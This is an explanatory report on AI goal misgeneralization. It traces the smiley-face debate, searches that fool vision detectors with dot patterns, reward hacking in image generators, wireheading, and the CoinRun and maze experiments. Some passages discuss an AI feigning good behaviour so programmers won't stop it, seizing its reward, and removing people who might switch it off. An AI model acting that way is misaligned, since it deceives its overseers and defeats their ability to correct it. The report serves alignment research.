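Yudkowsky argues that people's values help determine what they count as a smile. Hibbard sees at once that a molecular smiley face is not a smile, and Yudkowsky thinks this is because Hibbard doesn't want his AI to make them. Someone sorting artworks, by contrast, might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. New technology also creates cases that older examples don't cover. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off a patient's life support is murder, because nobody there was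 on life support.

### When the detector is right and the goal is still wrong

Yudkowsky describes another failure that a perfect detector would not prevent. Suppose the AI's concept covers every facial expression that Hibbard would call a smile and nothing else. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so the design seems to work. Yudkowsky writes that once the AI has advanced nanotechnology, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing".

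This AI identifies smiles correctly, but its trainers wanted people to be happy, and smiles were only a sign of that. More training pictures, such as molecular smiley faces labeled as negative examples, could correct a faulty boundary between smiles and other things. But a perfect smile detector will still detect smiles rather than happiness, however many pictures the trainers add.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that if the AI values the number of smiles, the few it gets from its programmers are trivial compared with the number it could make by copying faces. An AI that understood this would please its programmers mainly so that they would not stop it. Its good behaviour in training would then be very weak evidence of its goal.

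Hibbard had changed his proposal by the time of this argument. In the 2004 version, the machine learns a definition of happiness from people's expressions of agreement, and happiness under that definition reinforces all its other behavior. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise with agreement, because the AI might mass-produce whatever its concept treated as programmers saying yes. In his emails, he imagined tiny molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

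### Telling things apart and deciding which ones count

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the smiley-face story contradictory because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a smiling human face. He said even simple networks could learn the difference.

Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that an ordinary network could tell them apart, but thought this was irrelevant. A computer can tell that two images differ by comparing their pixels, but it needs information that is in neither image to decide which of them count as smiles. He illustrated this by reversing the tank story. Researchers who wanted to separate sunny days from cloudy ones could have used the same photographs and labels, and been dismayed when their network learned to detect tanks.

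Three days later, Hibbard (2006) replied that people depend on agreeing about classifications, and agree well enough to understand one another. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would learn to classify as people generally do if its training reinforced agreement with them. People would disagree about some cases, but hardly anyone thinks a molecular smiley face is a human being. He also no longer wanted to decide in advance how the machine would recognize people and their emotions, and thought it should keep learning as people changed.

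Hibbard's answer improves the boundary considerably, since the human consensus excludes molecular smiley faces when people are asked about them. But it relies on reinforcing agreement, which may lead a machine to value the chirping loudspeakers. A machine could also predict the consensus perfectly and still have some other goal.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made a similar objection in a comment on *Magical Categories*. He thought intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions. A superintelligent machine might turn the world into happy faces if that were its goal, but not because it had confused smiling faces with happy people. Yudkowsky replied that one thing falls under many deep abstractions, as an apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource. He added that Legg's point worked against Hibbard, because a machine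 that clearly distinguishes smiles from happiness, and whose training rewarded smiles, will go on pursuing smiles. Legg's objection is strong against the claim that the machine would confuse the two, but, as he accepted, it doesn't rule out a machine whose goal is smiling faces.

### Realistic faces and the "maximally-facelike image"

By 2022 neural networks could produce convincing photographs of people who don't exist. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used these images to question the idea that human values are "fragile". Yudkowsky had argued that an AI whose values left out just one component, such as boredom, might create a future in which the same perfect moment repeats forever. Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look human, yet networks that learn from many photographs don't leave out noses. She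 compared a person who omits boredom when writing down human values from memory to a child who omits the nose when drawing a face from memory. Apart from one image of neon green goo, she had found almost no blatantly abnormal faces when browsing a website of generated ones.

Training gives an AI values that differ somewhat from human ones, and Grace asks whether the difference is small enough. It need not be zero, since people's values also differ from one another. She thinks an AI that learned her values as well as networks learn faces might carry them out better than she does. She makes an exception for an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want, since its real values could be almost anything.

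Nate Soares, who posts online as So8res, answered, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". The faces on Grace's website are typical outputs of the generator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to make pictures while a discriminator learns to tell them from photographs. Soares was asking instead what would happen if somebody searched all possible images for the one that a network scored as most like a face.

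Some readers objected that people don't use image generators in this way. A generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and setting them all to zero, the centre of their range, produces an ordinary face. Diffusion models, which had largely replaced the older networks, start with random noise and remove it step by step until a realistic picture is left. Extra training makes their pictures more realistic without pushing them towards an extreme of "faceness".

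Soares's defenders answered that a planner does search for high scores. Someone who wants a very good essay wants the essay that scores highest for quality rather than the most probable essay, which one defender said would be a single word. An AI that chooses actions by how good it expects the results to be likewise looks for the highest-scoring plan, so its measure of goodness has to be right about the strangest plans it can find as well as typical ones.

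One critic proposed building the planner like a diffusion model, so that it would generate realistic plans that fit a goal. The danger would then be a poor detector paired with an excellent generator, which might produce a realistic corpse when asked for a happy person. Developers could reduce that risk by improving the detector along with the generator. A defender of Soares doubted that this would be enough for ambitious tasks, because a planner that keeps to typical plans can't do anything very new. He predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces, then pushed towards faces by a classifier, would produce nightmarish results. Another participant said that in existing diffusion planners, putting more weight on the score already produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

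Others thought Soares had missed Grace's point. She had claimed that networks can learn something complicated without leaving out anything important, not that a determined search would fail to find a detector's mistakes. That reading is fair, but it limits her conclusion, because an AI can have an accurate model of human values without having those values as its goal. People are also much better at recognising faces than good futures, so the examples an AI learns values from will contain more mistakes.

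Participants also disagreed about what Yudkowsky had originally claimed. One side said the worry had always been that an AI would understand human values and not care about them. A critic pointed to the 2008 essay, which says the real problem is communication, because no training data can fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good". If labelled data convey more than Yudkowsky expected, a faulty boundary is less likely. His defenders granted that the networks of 2022 had learned human concepts surprisingly well, but they doubted that an AI would understand goodness well enough while its trainers could still change its goals.

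The objection that people don't use image generators to search for high scores has since weakened, because developers now often improve generators by reinforcement learning against a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings. The generator learns to make whatever the reward model scores highly. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that many different reward models led generators to the same failure, producing images full of visual artifacts that still scored well. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking in image generation as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse.

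Combining several reward models only partly solved the problem. The Los Angeles team did better by adding a small reward model, trained on selected examples, that penalises artifacts. This supports the critic who wanted to improve the detector along with the generator, at least where people can see and label the artifacts.

### Searching for the highest score

Researchers can carry out the search that Soares had in mind. They start with any image and calculate, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the detector's output. They then nudge every pixel in the direction that raises the output, and repeat. The method is called activation maximization, and researchers often use it to find out what part of a network responds to. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies it to older convolutional networks and newer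 vision transformers, and also uses it to create images that fool these networks.

The search can adjust many numbers at once. A colour image 224 pixels on a side consists of 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. Imagine a simple detector that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, and every number moves by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the output, the output rises by about 15. Nobody looking at the image would notice the change. Real detectors are more complicated, but they also add up many small effects.

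Years ago, researchers found that early image classifiers labelled some images with high confidence even though people could not recognise them. Those classifiers were small by today's standards, so it was reasonable to hope that larger models with broader training would be harder to fool.

In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) tested this on two current families of vision model, OpenCLIP and DINOv3. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions. It converts images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a picture of a dog gets an embedding close to that of the words "a photo of a dog". Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. DINOv3 was trained on images alone, so for each target the team averaged the model's embeddings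 of 50 photographs of the same kind of object.

Their search needs no access to the inside of the model. It works like this:

1. Start with a blank white image and choose a target, such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel".
2. Pick one of the 150,528 numbers that has not yet changed, and give it a random value.
3. Ask the model how similar the new image is to the target, and keep the change only if the similarity has gone up.
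4. Repeat until the model has scored 50,000 changes.

The resulting pictures look like blank paper with a few coloured dots. For OpenCLIP, the search changed an average of 0.29% of the numbers that make up the image, or roughly 440 of them. OpenCLIP's average similarity to the target was 0.18 for the blank image, 0.27 for real photographs and 0.33 for the dotted images. Among 1,000 possible targets, OpenCLIP ranked the intended one first for 94% of the dotted images. DINOv3 did so for 86%, and its dotted images matched the target about as well as real photographs did. The effect appeared in several sizes of DINOv3.

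The search stops after 50,000 tries, so these images are not the highest-scoring ones possible. But the highest-scoring image must score at least as well as the dots, so for OpenCLIP it is usually not one of the ordinary photographs in the comparison. Gupta and colleagues searched for kinds of object and for captions, not for smiles, though the method does not depend on the target.

Other work from the past two years also gives little reason to think that size solves the problem. In *When Surfaces Lie* (2026), wrinkle-like distortions of photographs cut the accuracy of four CLIP-type models by 32 to 54 percentage points, with the largest model losing the least. That experiment made models miss objects that were there, which is easier than finding the input a model scores highest. Fort and Whitaker (2025) wrote in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* that special training against such attacks had helped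 on small datasets but that nobody had a solution for large models.

More encouragingly, Fort and Whitaker also produced recognisable pictures using CLIP without training it further. When they searched for a high CLIP score by changing pixels directly, they got patterns that looked like noise. They then built the image as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour up to the full 224 by 224 grid, and adjusted all the layers together while randomly shifting the image and adding noise. The results included pictures of an Icelandic eruption and of Cambridge on a winter night. Many images match any given description, some natural and some meaningless, and the layers steer the search towards natural ones. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the same method because images from an unrestricted search exploit the quirks of one model and seldom work on another.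 Gupta and colleagues similarly found that dots made for OpenCLIP transferred poorly to DINOv3, and vice versa.

The answer to Soares's challenge therefore depends on how the search is restricted. With the same detector, an unrestricted search finds images that look nothing like the target, while a search with the right restrictions finds natural-looking ones. People chose those restrictions because they wanted natural pictures. A planner that optimized only for a high score would have no reason to keep them.

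Even in the restricted search, Fort and Whitaker had to penalise images containing text, because otherwise the images CLIP scored highest tended to spell out the description. A machine searching for the most smile-like object by CLIP's scores might therefore choose a sign with the word "smile" on it.

### Finding smiles or making the detector fire

In these experiments, researchers ran the search, and the vision model only supplied the scores. The results show that many detectors have inputs an agent could exploit, but not that any agent would want to. Whether an agent would want to depends on the detector's role in the agent's goal.

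An agent can use a detector just to find things. Some household robots, for example, use CLIP to locate objects, and text in the camera's view can mislead them. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) explains that this text competes with the visual evidence in determining CLIP's final score. A robot that brings a box labelled "cup" is mistaken about where the cup is, because it used the detector's activation (the strength of its signal) as evidence about cups. An agent that aimed at the activation itself would be satisfied with the box even if it knew there was no cup.

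Hibbard himself drew a related distinction in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). An agent whose goal concerns what it observes can satisfy that goal by tampering with its observations, which he called self-delusion. He proposed defining the goal in terms of the agent's learned model of the world instead. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the contrast precise. An agent that values its reward signal gets the most from a delusion that fixes the signal at its maximum of 1, whereas an agent that values the underlying state of the world has no incentive to delude itself. According to the paper, however, an agent still learning what to value may steer its evidence towards goals that are easier to satisfy.

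An agent could build molecular smiley faces without aiming to activate its own smile detector. Suppose a planner imagines possible futures and has its smile detector score each one. This is a search like the one in *SPOOK*, but through futures instead of pixels, and a future full of molecular smiley faces might score highest. The agent would then build them. It aims for the things its detector currently classes as smiles, and it would count the faces as smiles even if no camera ever saw them.

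The table compares this agent with one that wants real smiles and one that wants its detector to fire. It assumes that each agent understands how its detector works.

| Situation | Wants people to smile | Wants what its detector now classes as smiles | Wants its detector to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns that a pattern of dots fools the detector | Ignores the dots | May print as many as it can | Holds the dots in front of its camera |
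| It could make someone smile out of the camera's view | Has a reason to | Has a reason to | Has no reason to |
| A switch sets the activation to its maximum | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Presses it |
| Somebody offers a detector that fires at everything | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

An agent with any of the three goals might walk up to a poster of a smiling face. Pressing the switch is much better evidence, because only an agent that wants the activation has a direct reason to press it. However, an agent that does not understand the switch might ignore it whatever its goal, and one that suspects a test might leave it alone to avoid correction. Researchers can also change an activation directly, as some have done in a maze-playing network, and watch what the agent does. An agent that wants people to smile should look for the person it seems to have seen, while one that wants the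 activation should try to keep it high.

Which goal training favours depends on what happens when the detector is wrong. Suppose the trainer presses a reward button only when a person really smiles. The agent then gets no reward when the detector fires at a poster, so training favours policies that don't rely on the activation alone. If the detector itself supplies the reward, as in Hibbard's original plan, the agent gets as much reward for a poster as for a person. If the detector never makes a mistake in training and the agent cannot tamper with it, pursuing smiles and pursuing the activation earn the same reward.

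Only the agent that wants its detector to fire resembles an AI that seizes its reward. Both pursue a signal that they could hold at its maximum without any smiles, and both have a reason to keep people from resetting that signal. In Hibbard's original plan, the detector's output was the machine's reinforcement, so the two signals would be the same. In Turner's thought experiment, the reward comes from the trainer's button, so an agent that forced its own smile detector to fire would get no reward for doing so.

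This resemblance is a poor predictor of how much harm an agent would do. An agent that copies smiling faces does not tamper with its reward, but it could use any amount of matter and would have little regard for the people whose faces it copied. An agent that wants an activation might need only one switch. A commenter on *Magical Categories* thought AIs able to rewrite their own goals would fail in this self-contained way, without destroying the world. But if the agent cares how long the activation lasts, it has the same reason as Bostrom's reward-seeker to gather resources and remove anyone who might turn it off.

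## Game agents that run to the end of the level or the corner of the maze

Nobody has built Hibbard's machine or trained Turner's smile-seeking agent, so arguments about them rest on prediction. But researchers have run a much smaller version of the experiment in video games. They give an agent a correct reward, pair it with something else throughout training, and then separate the two to see which one the agent follows.

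### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a platform game from Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

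The team trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, using PPO, one of the policy-gradient methods that Turner's essay covers. An agent can't memorise a route through so many levels, so it has to learn general skills such as jumping over gaps and dodging enemies. But in every level, running to the right earned exactly as much reward as going to the coin.

The team then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The result held when the team repeated the training from different random starting points.

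In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that kept moving right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. An agent can therefore pick up many coins by accident on its way to the end. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in view behind the agent.

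Langosco and colleagues similarly compared their trained agents with a hypothetical agent that could not see the coin. The trained agents missed the coin less often than this agent would, so the coin may have weakly attracted them.

When the team put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often in the test, and larger shares helped more. An agent that always runs right can miss a randomly placed coin and its reward, so training on these levels can favour going to the coin.

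Running right is a perverse proxy in the sense defined earlier, because an agent can do it perfectly without collecting any coins. It is harmless here only because a character in a platform game can't do anything worse than miss a coin. The experiment shows that a correct reward can produce a capable agent with the wrong goal, but not how much damage such an agent would do with more power.

### What the reward estimate had learned

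PPO trains two parts of the network together. The actor, which is the policy, chooses the moves. The critic estimates from the same screen how much reward is still to come. Training makes a move more likely if it leads to more reward than the critic estimated, and less likely if it leads to less. After training, the actor chooses its moves without using the critic. But the critic is the closest thing in the network to a representation of reward, which is a reason to examine what it learned.

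Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also analyzed which pixels affected the estimate most, and found that the wall at the end of the level mattered at least as much as the coin.

The critic had therefore learned a proxy of its own. To check whether the actor shared it, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training, so an agent trying to reach the highest estimate would have stopped there or come back. The agent instead kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, which also rules out the wall as its goal. The researchers call the actor's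 goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because the actor learned from a critic whose estimates already relied on a flawed proxy.

These agents fit Turner's account well. Reward shaped them, but they passed up coins that would have earned it and ran past the point where their own network predicted the most reward. However, the game is a poor test of whether training can produce reward-seeking. CoinRun offers no way to get reward without the coin, so an agent can't show that it is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The actor's only input is the screen, so an agent jumping against the wall can't tell that it has received no reward. A network this simple also lacks the understanding of the world that Christiano assumes.

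### Cheese in the corner and yellow gems

In the team's first maze experiment, a mouse earned reward by reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner anyway.

They then trained other mice with the cheese placed at random in a region 1 to 16 squares across at that corner. The larger the region, the better the mice did in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the mice kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the team, since the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the cheese. One possible explanation is that a mouse can do well with a medium-sized region by heading for the corner and going to the cheese once it is close.

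The second maze experiment trained the mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so that it could not rely on location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The mouse had learned to follow colour rather than shape, and it went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to get there.

The mouse had the wrong goal only if the trainers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things. Training contained no information about which they meant, so the network's inductive bias determined which goal it learned. In the same way, Yudkowsky's eleven labelled pictures did not determine whether a molecular smiley face counts as a smile.

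### Inside a maze-solving network

Turner later joined a team that studied the internals of one of these maze networks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network with 3.5 million weights that Langosco's team had trained with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

They first studied the mouse's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where it comes to a fork, with the cheese one way and the corner the other. Predicting that the mouse would always reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using only three distances: the straight-line distances from the corner to the cheese and from the fork to the cheese, and the walking distance from the fork to the cheese. So the mouse's choice depended partly on the layout of the maze.

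The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close to the fork in a straight line, even after the team controlled for the number of steps. Straight-line distance mattered even though walls could make the path long and the network received the whole maze as input. More than a dozen other networks, trained with the cheese in different regions, mostly showed the same pattern.

About halfway through the network, the image of the maze has become 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations, like a coarse map of the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. The team looked through the channels by eye and found 11 with high activations where the cheese was.

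To check that these channels carried the position of the cheese, the researchers ran the network on one maze while replacing the activations in all 11 channels with activations from another. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's position, though they also carry a little other information.

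The team then tried to steer the mouse by setting a single activation in one channel to a high value, as if there were cheese at the corresponding spot in the maze. The mouse often walked there and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for spots near the route from the mouse's starting corner to the top right.

To measure this, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated the mouse's average probability of taking each correct step along the path to the chosen square. In mazes 13 squares across, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square produced an even higher average, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

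Another method changes many activations at once. The researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference in activations. Subtracting this difference in later runs made the mouse ignore the cheese. Turner constructed a similar set of numbers for the top right corner, and adding it drew the mouse there. The two changes could be combined to some extent, which suggests that the network handles the attraction of the cheese and of the corner at least partly separately.

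The 11 channels may be closer to a belief about where the cheese is than to a desire for it, since a mouse that had learned to run away from cheese would need channels like these too. This mouse approaches the cheese because of how later layers turn the cheese's position into moves. The edited activation acts like false evidence about the cheese, and the mouse goes to the place it indicates. This fits the last section's description of an agent that uses a detector to find things, and it gives no sign that the mouse wants the activation itself.

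### Whether the mouse has a goal or a set of habits

Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test for whether an agent is pursuing a goal. The test checks whether the agent's path is more probable if the agent is heading for some particular square or if it is a "device" that reacts in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it.

They tried the test on paths they had generated in a grid 20 squares across. One set imitated a goal-misgeneralizing agent, which walks efficiently to where the target used to be. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the path came from an agent. The probability was about 0.07 for another set, which imitated an agent whose skills had failed and which wandered at random unless it happened upon its old route. By this standard, a mouse that finds its way to the corner of an unfamiliar maze is pursuing a goal. But the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in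 complex environments, and it uses only behaviour, so it can't show whether one goal or several influences produced the path.

Evidence from inside the network suggests that the mouse is drawn to both the cheese and the corner, and that the strength of each attraction depends on the maze. Each attraction is more flexible than an ordinary habit, because the mouse does not repeat a memorised route and will walk to a new place if the researchers edit one number. The network can reasonably be described as having two competing goal-like tendencies.

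This is close to what Turner expected of the smile-trained agent early in its training, and to the shards of shard theory. It is weaker evidence about how the values of a generally intelligent agent would turn out, which is what he and Wentworth disagreed on. The maze network has no memory, so it chooses each move from the current picture alone and can't reflect on sometimes pursuing cheese and sometimes a corner. A more capable agent might notice the conflict and resolve it.

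Later work suggests that networks may also manage several targets in different ways. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extended the maze study to an agent with more than one thing to collect. Its main finding was that the agent chose between targets by spatial gating rather than by a specialised channel for each target. Strongly negative activations marked regions of interest and became much more positive as the agent collected the items there.

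### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

In CoinRun, putting the coin elsewhere in just 2% of training levels helped a great deal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose theorem about proxy goals appears earlier in this report, studied what happens when such levels are rarer.

Suppose that the cheese is outside the corner in one training level in a thousand. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets the maximum score on the other 999 levels and nothing on this one, so its expected return is only 0.1% below the maximum. Training can easily leave such a small shortfall uncorrected. If the trainers draw 1,000 levels at random, there's a 37% chance that the cheese will be in the corner in all of them. After training, however, the mouse may meet only levels where the cheese is somewhere else, and it would score nothing on any of them.

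The remedy is to train on different levels. An agent's regret on a level is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score. In minimax regret training, an adversary searches for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 on the ordinary levels and 1 on the separating level. The adversary therefore concentrates on the separating level, and an error that lowered the score by 0.1% in ordinary training now lowers it by nearly 100%. The adversary can find this level from regret alone, without being told that the proxy is a corner.

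Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works under ideal conditions. Since the agent can see which level it is in, some policy plays every level as well as possible and so has no regret. If training reduces the agent's regret to ε or less on the worst possible mix of levels, its regret is at most ε on any other mix. In the earlier example, with the same tolerance of 0.02, the later shortfall would be at most 0.02 instead of more than 0.45.

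An adversary that selected mazes only for low scores would work less well. It might select a maze in which walls surround the cheese, where every agent scores 0 and there is nothing to learn. Regret in that maze is also 0, so an adversary that selects for high regret would not select it.

The team tested the idea in small grid mazes, varying how many levels separated the corner from the cheese, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced corner-seeking mice until the share reached about 10%. In a second set of mazes, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough to prevent proxy-seeking. Together with CoinRun's 2%, these results suggest that trainers could not rely on any single share.

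The regret methods stored the levels with the highest estimated regret and trained the agent on them repeatedly. All of them succeeded in the corner mazes when 1% of levels were separating. The most advanced method also created new levels by making small changes to stored ones. When the researchers gave it the exact best score for each level, it avoided goal misgeneralization at every nonzero share of separating levels they tried.

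The weaker versions failed when separating levels were very rare, because the adversary can't store a level it has never come across. With no separating levels at all, the method worked only if its changes to levels could create one, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner.

The methods also depended on good estimates of regret. In practice nobody knows the best possible score on each level, so the team used the highest score the agent had ever achieved there. If a mouse has never found the cheese in some maze, its best and current scores are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0 even though its true regret is 1. In a more complicated game with keys and chests, agents seldom reached high scores by chance, and the estimates were so poor that training with the most flexible adversary worked less well than ordinary training.

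Two other groups tried different ways to supply the missing information. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, paused a mouse's training two-thirds of the way through and gave records of its runs to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model. In 80% of queries, the model's output identified that the mouse had no way to tell the cheese apart from its location. The researchers then recorded the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places, used GPT-4 Turbo to compare 1,800 pairs of runs, and trained a reward model on the comparisons. They finished training the mouse in the original mazes, using this reward model instead of the true reward.

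The mouse later did better in unfamiliar mazes for seven sizes of the region where the cheese had been placed, but no better for three, including the one where the cheese had always been in exactly the same corner. The reward model had learned to penalise going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, so the penalty never applied in mazes where the cheese was always in the corner.

Armstrong and colleagues let their CoinRun agent explore 50 of the new levels without any reward. Their algorithm compared what the agent saw with the training levels and produced two possible rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the coin reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards, without a person's help, got it in 65.42%.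 These gains are encouraging, but the algorithm is proprietary and the study's lead author works for the company that developed it.

All these remedies need a situation in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour, and reliable feedback about which one to prefer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both as assumptions. In a game, trainers can easily create such a situation by moving a coin or a piece of cheese. For an agent trained on smiles, they would have to convincingly simulate a chance to drug people or paralyse their faces before the agent could do it in reality. They would also have to get the reward right in a situation that nobody has seen. More varied training is a good remedy for a simple proxy that trainers can guess or an adversary can find, but it's much less clear that it would work for proxies that appear only when an agent becomes very capable.

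### Predicting the goal from the training history

The game experiments described so far each start with a particular proxy. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether they could predict an agent's goal from its training history. The question matters because developers train many current AI systems in several stages, some intended to shape the system's values.

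They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes made 12 possible goals, and they trained one agent on each. They then retrained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second goal. This gave 108 agents, including the original 12.

In the test, each agent faced two objects at a time, including objects with a colour or shape it had never seen. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 pairs, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if either.

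The agents' choices were mostly consistent, even though nothing in training had taught them to choose between objects. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, much like a chess player's rating, so that the difference between two scores predicted the agent's choice. Using scores from three-quarters of the pairs, they correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding those too close to call.

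Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour. Crosses mattered most, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, mattered least. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red things and only weakly favoured diamonds. Langosco and colleagues' mouse, by contrast, had followed colour rather than shape. The two groups used different networks and pictures, so neither result supports a general rule about which proxy an agent will learn.

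Brown and Young also built a mathematical model of how training changes these preferences. It assigns a strength to each feature and to each pair of features, according to how much training on one affects the value of the other. The overlap between two objects is the sum of the strengths that link their features. If an agent starts with no preferences, then after training on a goal:

value of another object ÷ value of the goal = overlap of the object with the goal ÷ overlap of the goal with itself

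For example, the fitted strengths are 8.88 for crosses and 4.52 for red. After small adjustments for links between different features, a red cross has an overlap of 12.57 with itself, 7.87 with a blue cross and 3.10 with a red ring. The model therefore predicts that an agent trained on a red cross will value a blue cross 63% as much as its goal and a red ring 25% as much. For an agent trained on a red diamond, the figures are 42% for a blue diamond and 47% for a red ring, because diamonds have a strength of only 3.50.

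Agents often kept their early preferences through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the first could limit what the agent learned from the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

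A likely explanation is that an agent already drawn to red things finds the red cross quickly, so training has little left to correct. Some agents' scores did not drop when their goal changed to one that shared a feature they already pursued. Brown and Young point to a similar effect in animals called blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone later played with it. Similarly, a proxy that already earns the reward can keep an agent from learning the intended goal.

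To see which parts of the training history mattered, they compared versions of the model that used different information. They added 190 agents that had trained with a second, irrelevant object in the maze, for a total of 298. The table gives the share of preferences each version predicted correctly, again leaving out close calls.

| What the model used | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|
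| All the training goals, in order | 87.7% |
| All the training goals, ignoring their order | 87.1% |
| All the training goals, but no links between different features | 84.2% |
| Only the last training goal | 77.3% |

Predictions based on the last goal alone were noticeably worse than those based on the whole history. The order of the goals mattered when two goals shared a feature, but it added little to the predictions overall. Brown and Young calculated these figures on the same agents they used to fit the model, though its errors were almost as small for held-out agents. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the two-stage agents much better than chance.

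The persistence of early goals gives some support to the friction argument about the smile-trained agent, that habits formed early tend to last. The support is limited because most of the second-stage mazes had no blue diamonds, so an agent lost nothing by continuing to like them. For the friction argument to hold, an early proxy must survive even when a better way to earn reward is available.

Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. They fitted the model's 57 parameters to about 82,000 test results, each recording how one agent behaved with one pair of objects. The model can therefore predict the effect of a new training history once researchers have measured how strongly each feature influences agents of that kind. To measure this, they had to observe many agents in unfamiliar situations. Such testing is safe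 when the worst an agent can do is walk to the wrong object.

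## Agents that gather useless keys or follow a misleading guide

In most of the game experiments so far, the proxy was a place or a colour that happened to accompany the reward. An agent can also learn to pursue something it needs to get the reward. An agent pursues an instrumental goal as a means to something else and a terminal goal for its own sake. A person who starts saving money to buy a house might gradually come to save for its own sake. Training can have a similar effect on an agent. Because the reward arrives only after the useful step, credit assignment may strengthen the agent's pursuit of that step even in situations where it is no use.

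### Keys and chests

In another of their games, Langosco and colleagues put keys and chests in a maze. An agent that walks over a key adds it to an inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. If the agent reaches a chest with a key, the chest opens and the agent uses up one key. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens but nothing for collecting keys.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In a training maze with three keys and six chests, each key opens one chest, so an agent that cared only about opening chests would still collect every key. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, three of the keys are useless. The trained agent routinely collected all the keys anyway before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible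 while sometimes visiting chests.

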